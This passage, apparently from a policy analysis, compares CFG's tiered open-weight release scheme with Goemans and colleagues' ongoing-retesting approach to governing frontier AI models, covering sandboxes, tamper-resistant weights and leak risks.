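Under *Beyond the Binary*, most models could remain fully open. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, through an application process like the one UK Biobank uses for health data. Others could use the model without obtaining its weights, in a controlled environment called a *sandbox*. Government AI safety institutes would lead work on the thresholds, because formal international standards take too long. CFG accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any level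 of open release.

CFG also wants more research on safeguards built into a model's weights. One method is meant to make a model resist harmful retraining, and another would encrypt the parameters so that only people with a key could modify them. If these methods worked, they would address mitigation failure in open models, a problem for which Goemans and colleagues offer little. CFG describes these methods as early-stage and technically demanding.

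The two proposals conflict over how much testing before release can justify. CFG would open a model once there is credible evidence that its developer can effectively mitigate the risks. Goemans and colleagues argue that such evidence is becoming less reliable because testers can't anticipate everything people will later do with a model. For example, Z.ai improved GLM-5.2 within two months of its release.

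They also differ on what happens after a mistake. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to keep retesting and to adjust their safeguards. CFG's scheme allows this while a model is in a sandbox, but not after full release.

For closed models, Goemans and colleagues have the better plan, since the developer can act on what it learns. For open weights, CFG is right to focus on the release decision, because most of the later controls fail once someone runs the model privately. The test used to make that decision would have to meet the stricter standard that Goemans and colleagues describe, which considers a well-resourced attacker over a period of years.

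A developer could combine the two approaches by keeping a new model in a sandbox for some months and retesting it as new methods appear before deciding whether to publish the weights. Letting approved users download the weights is a riskier intermediate step, because one leak can make the weights public, as happened with LLaMA. The developer would lose users if a competitor published a similar model before the developer decided, so few companies are likely to wait unless others do too.
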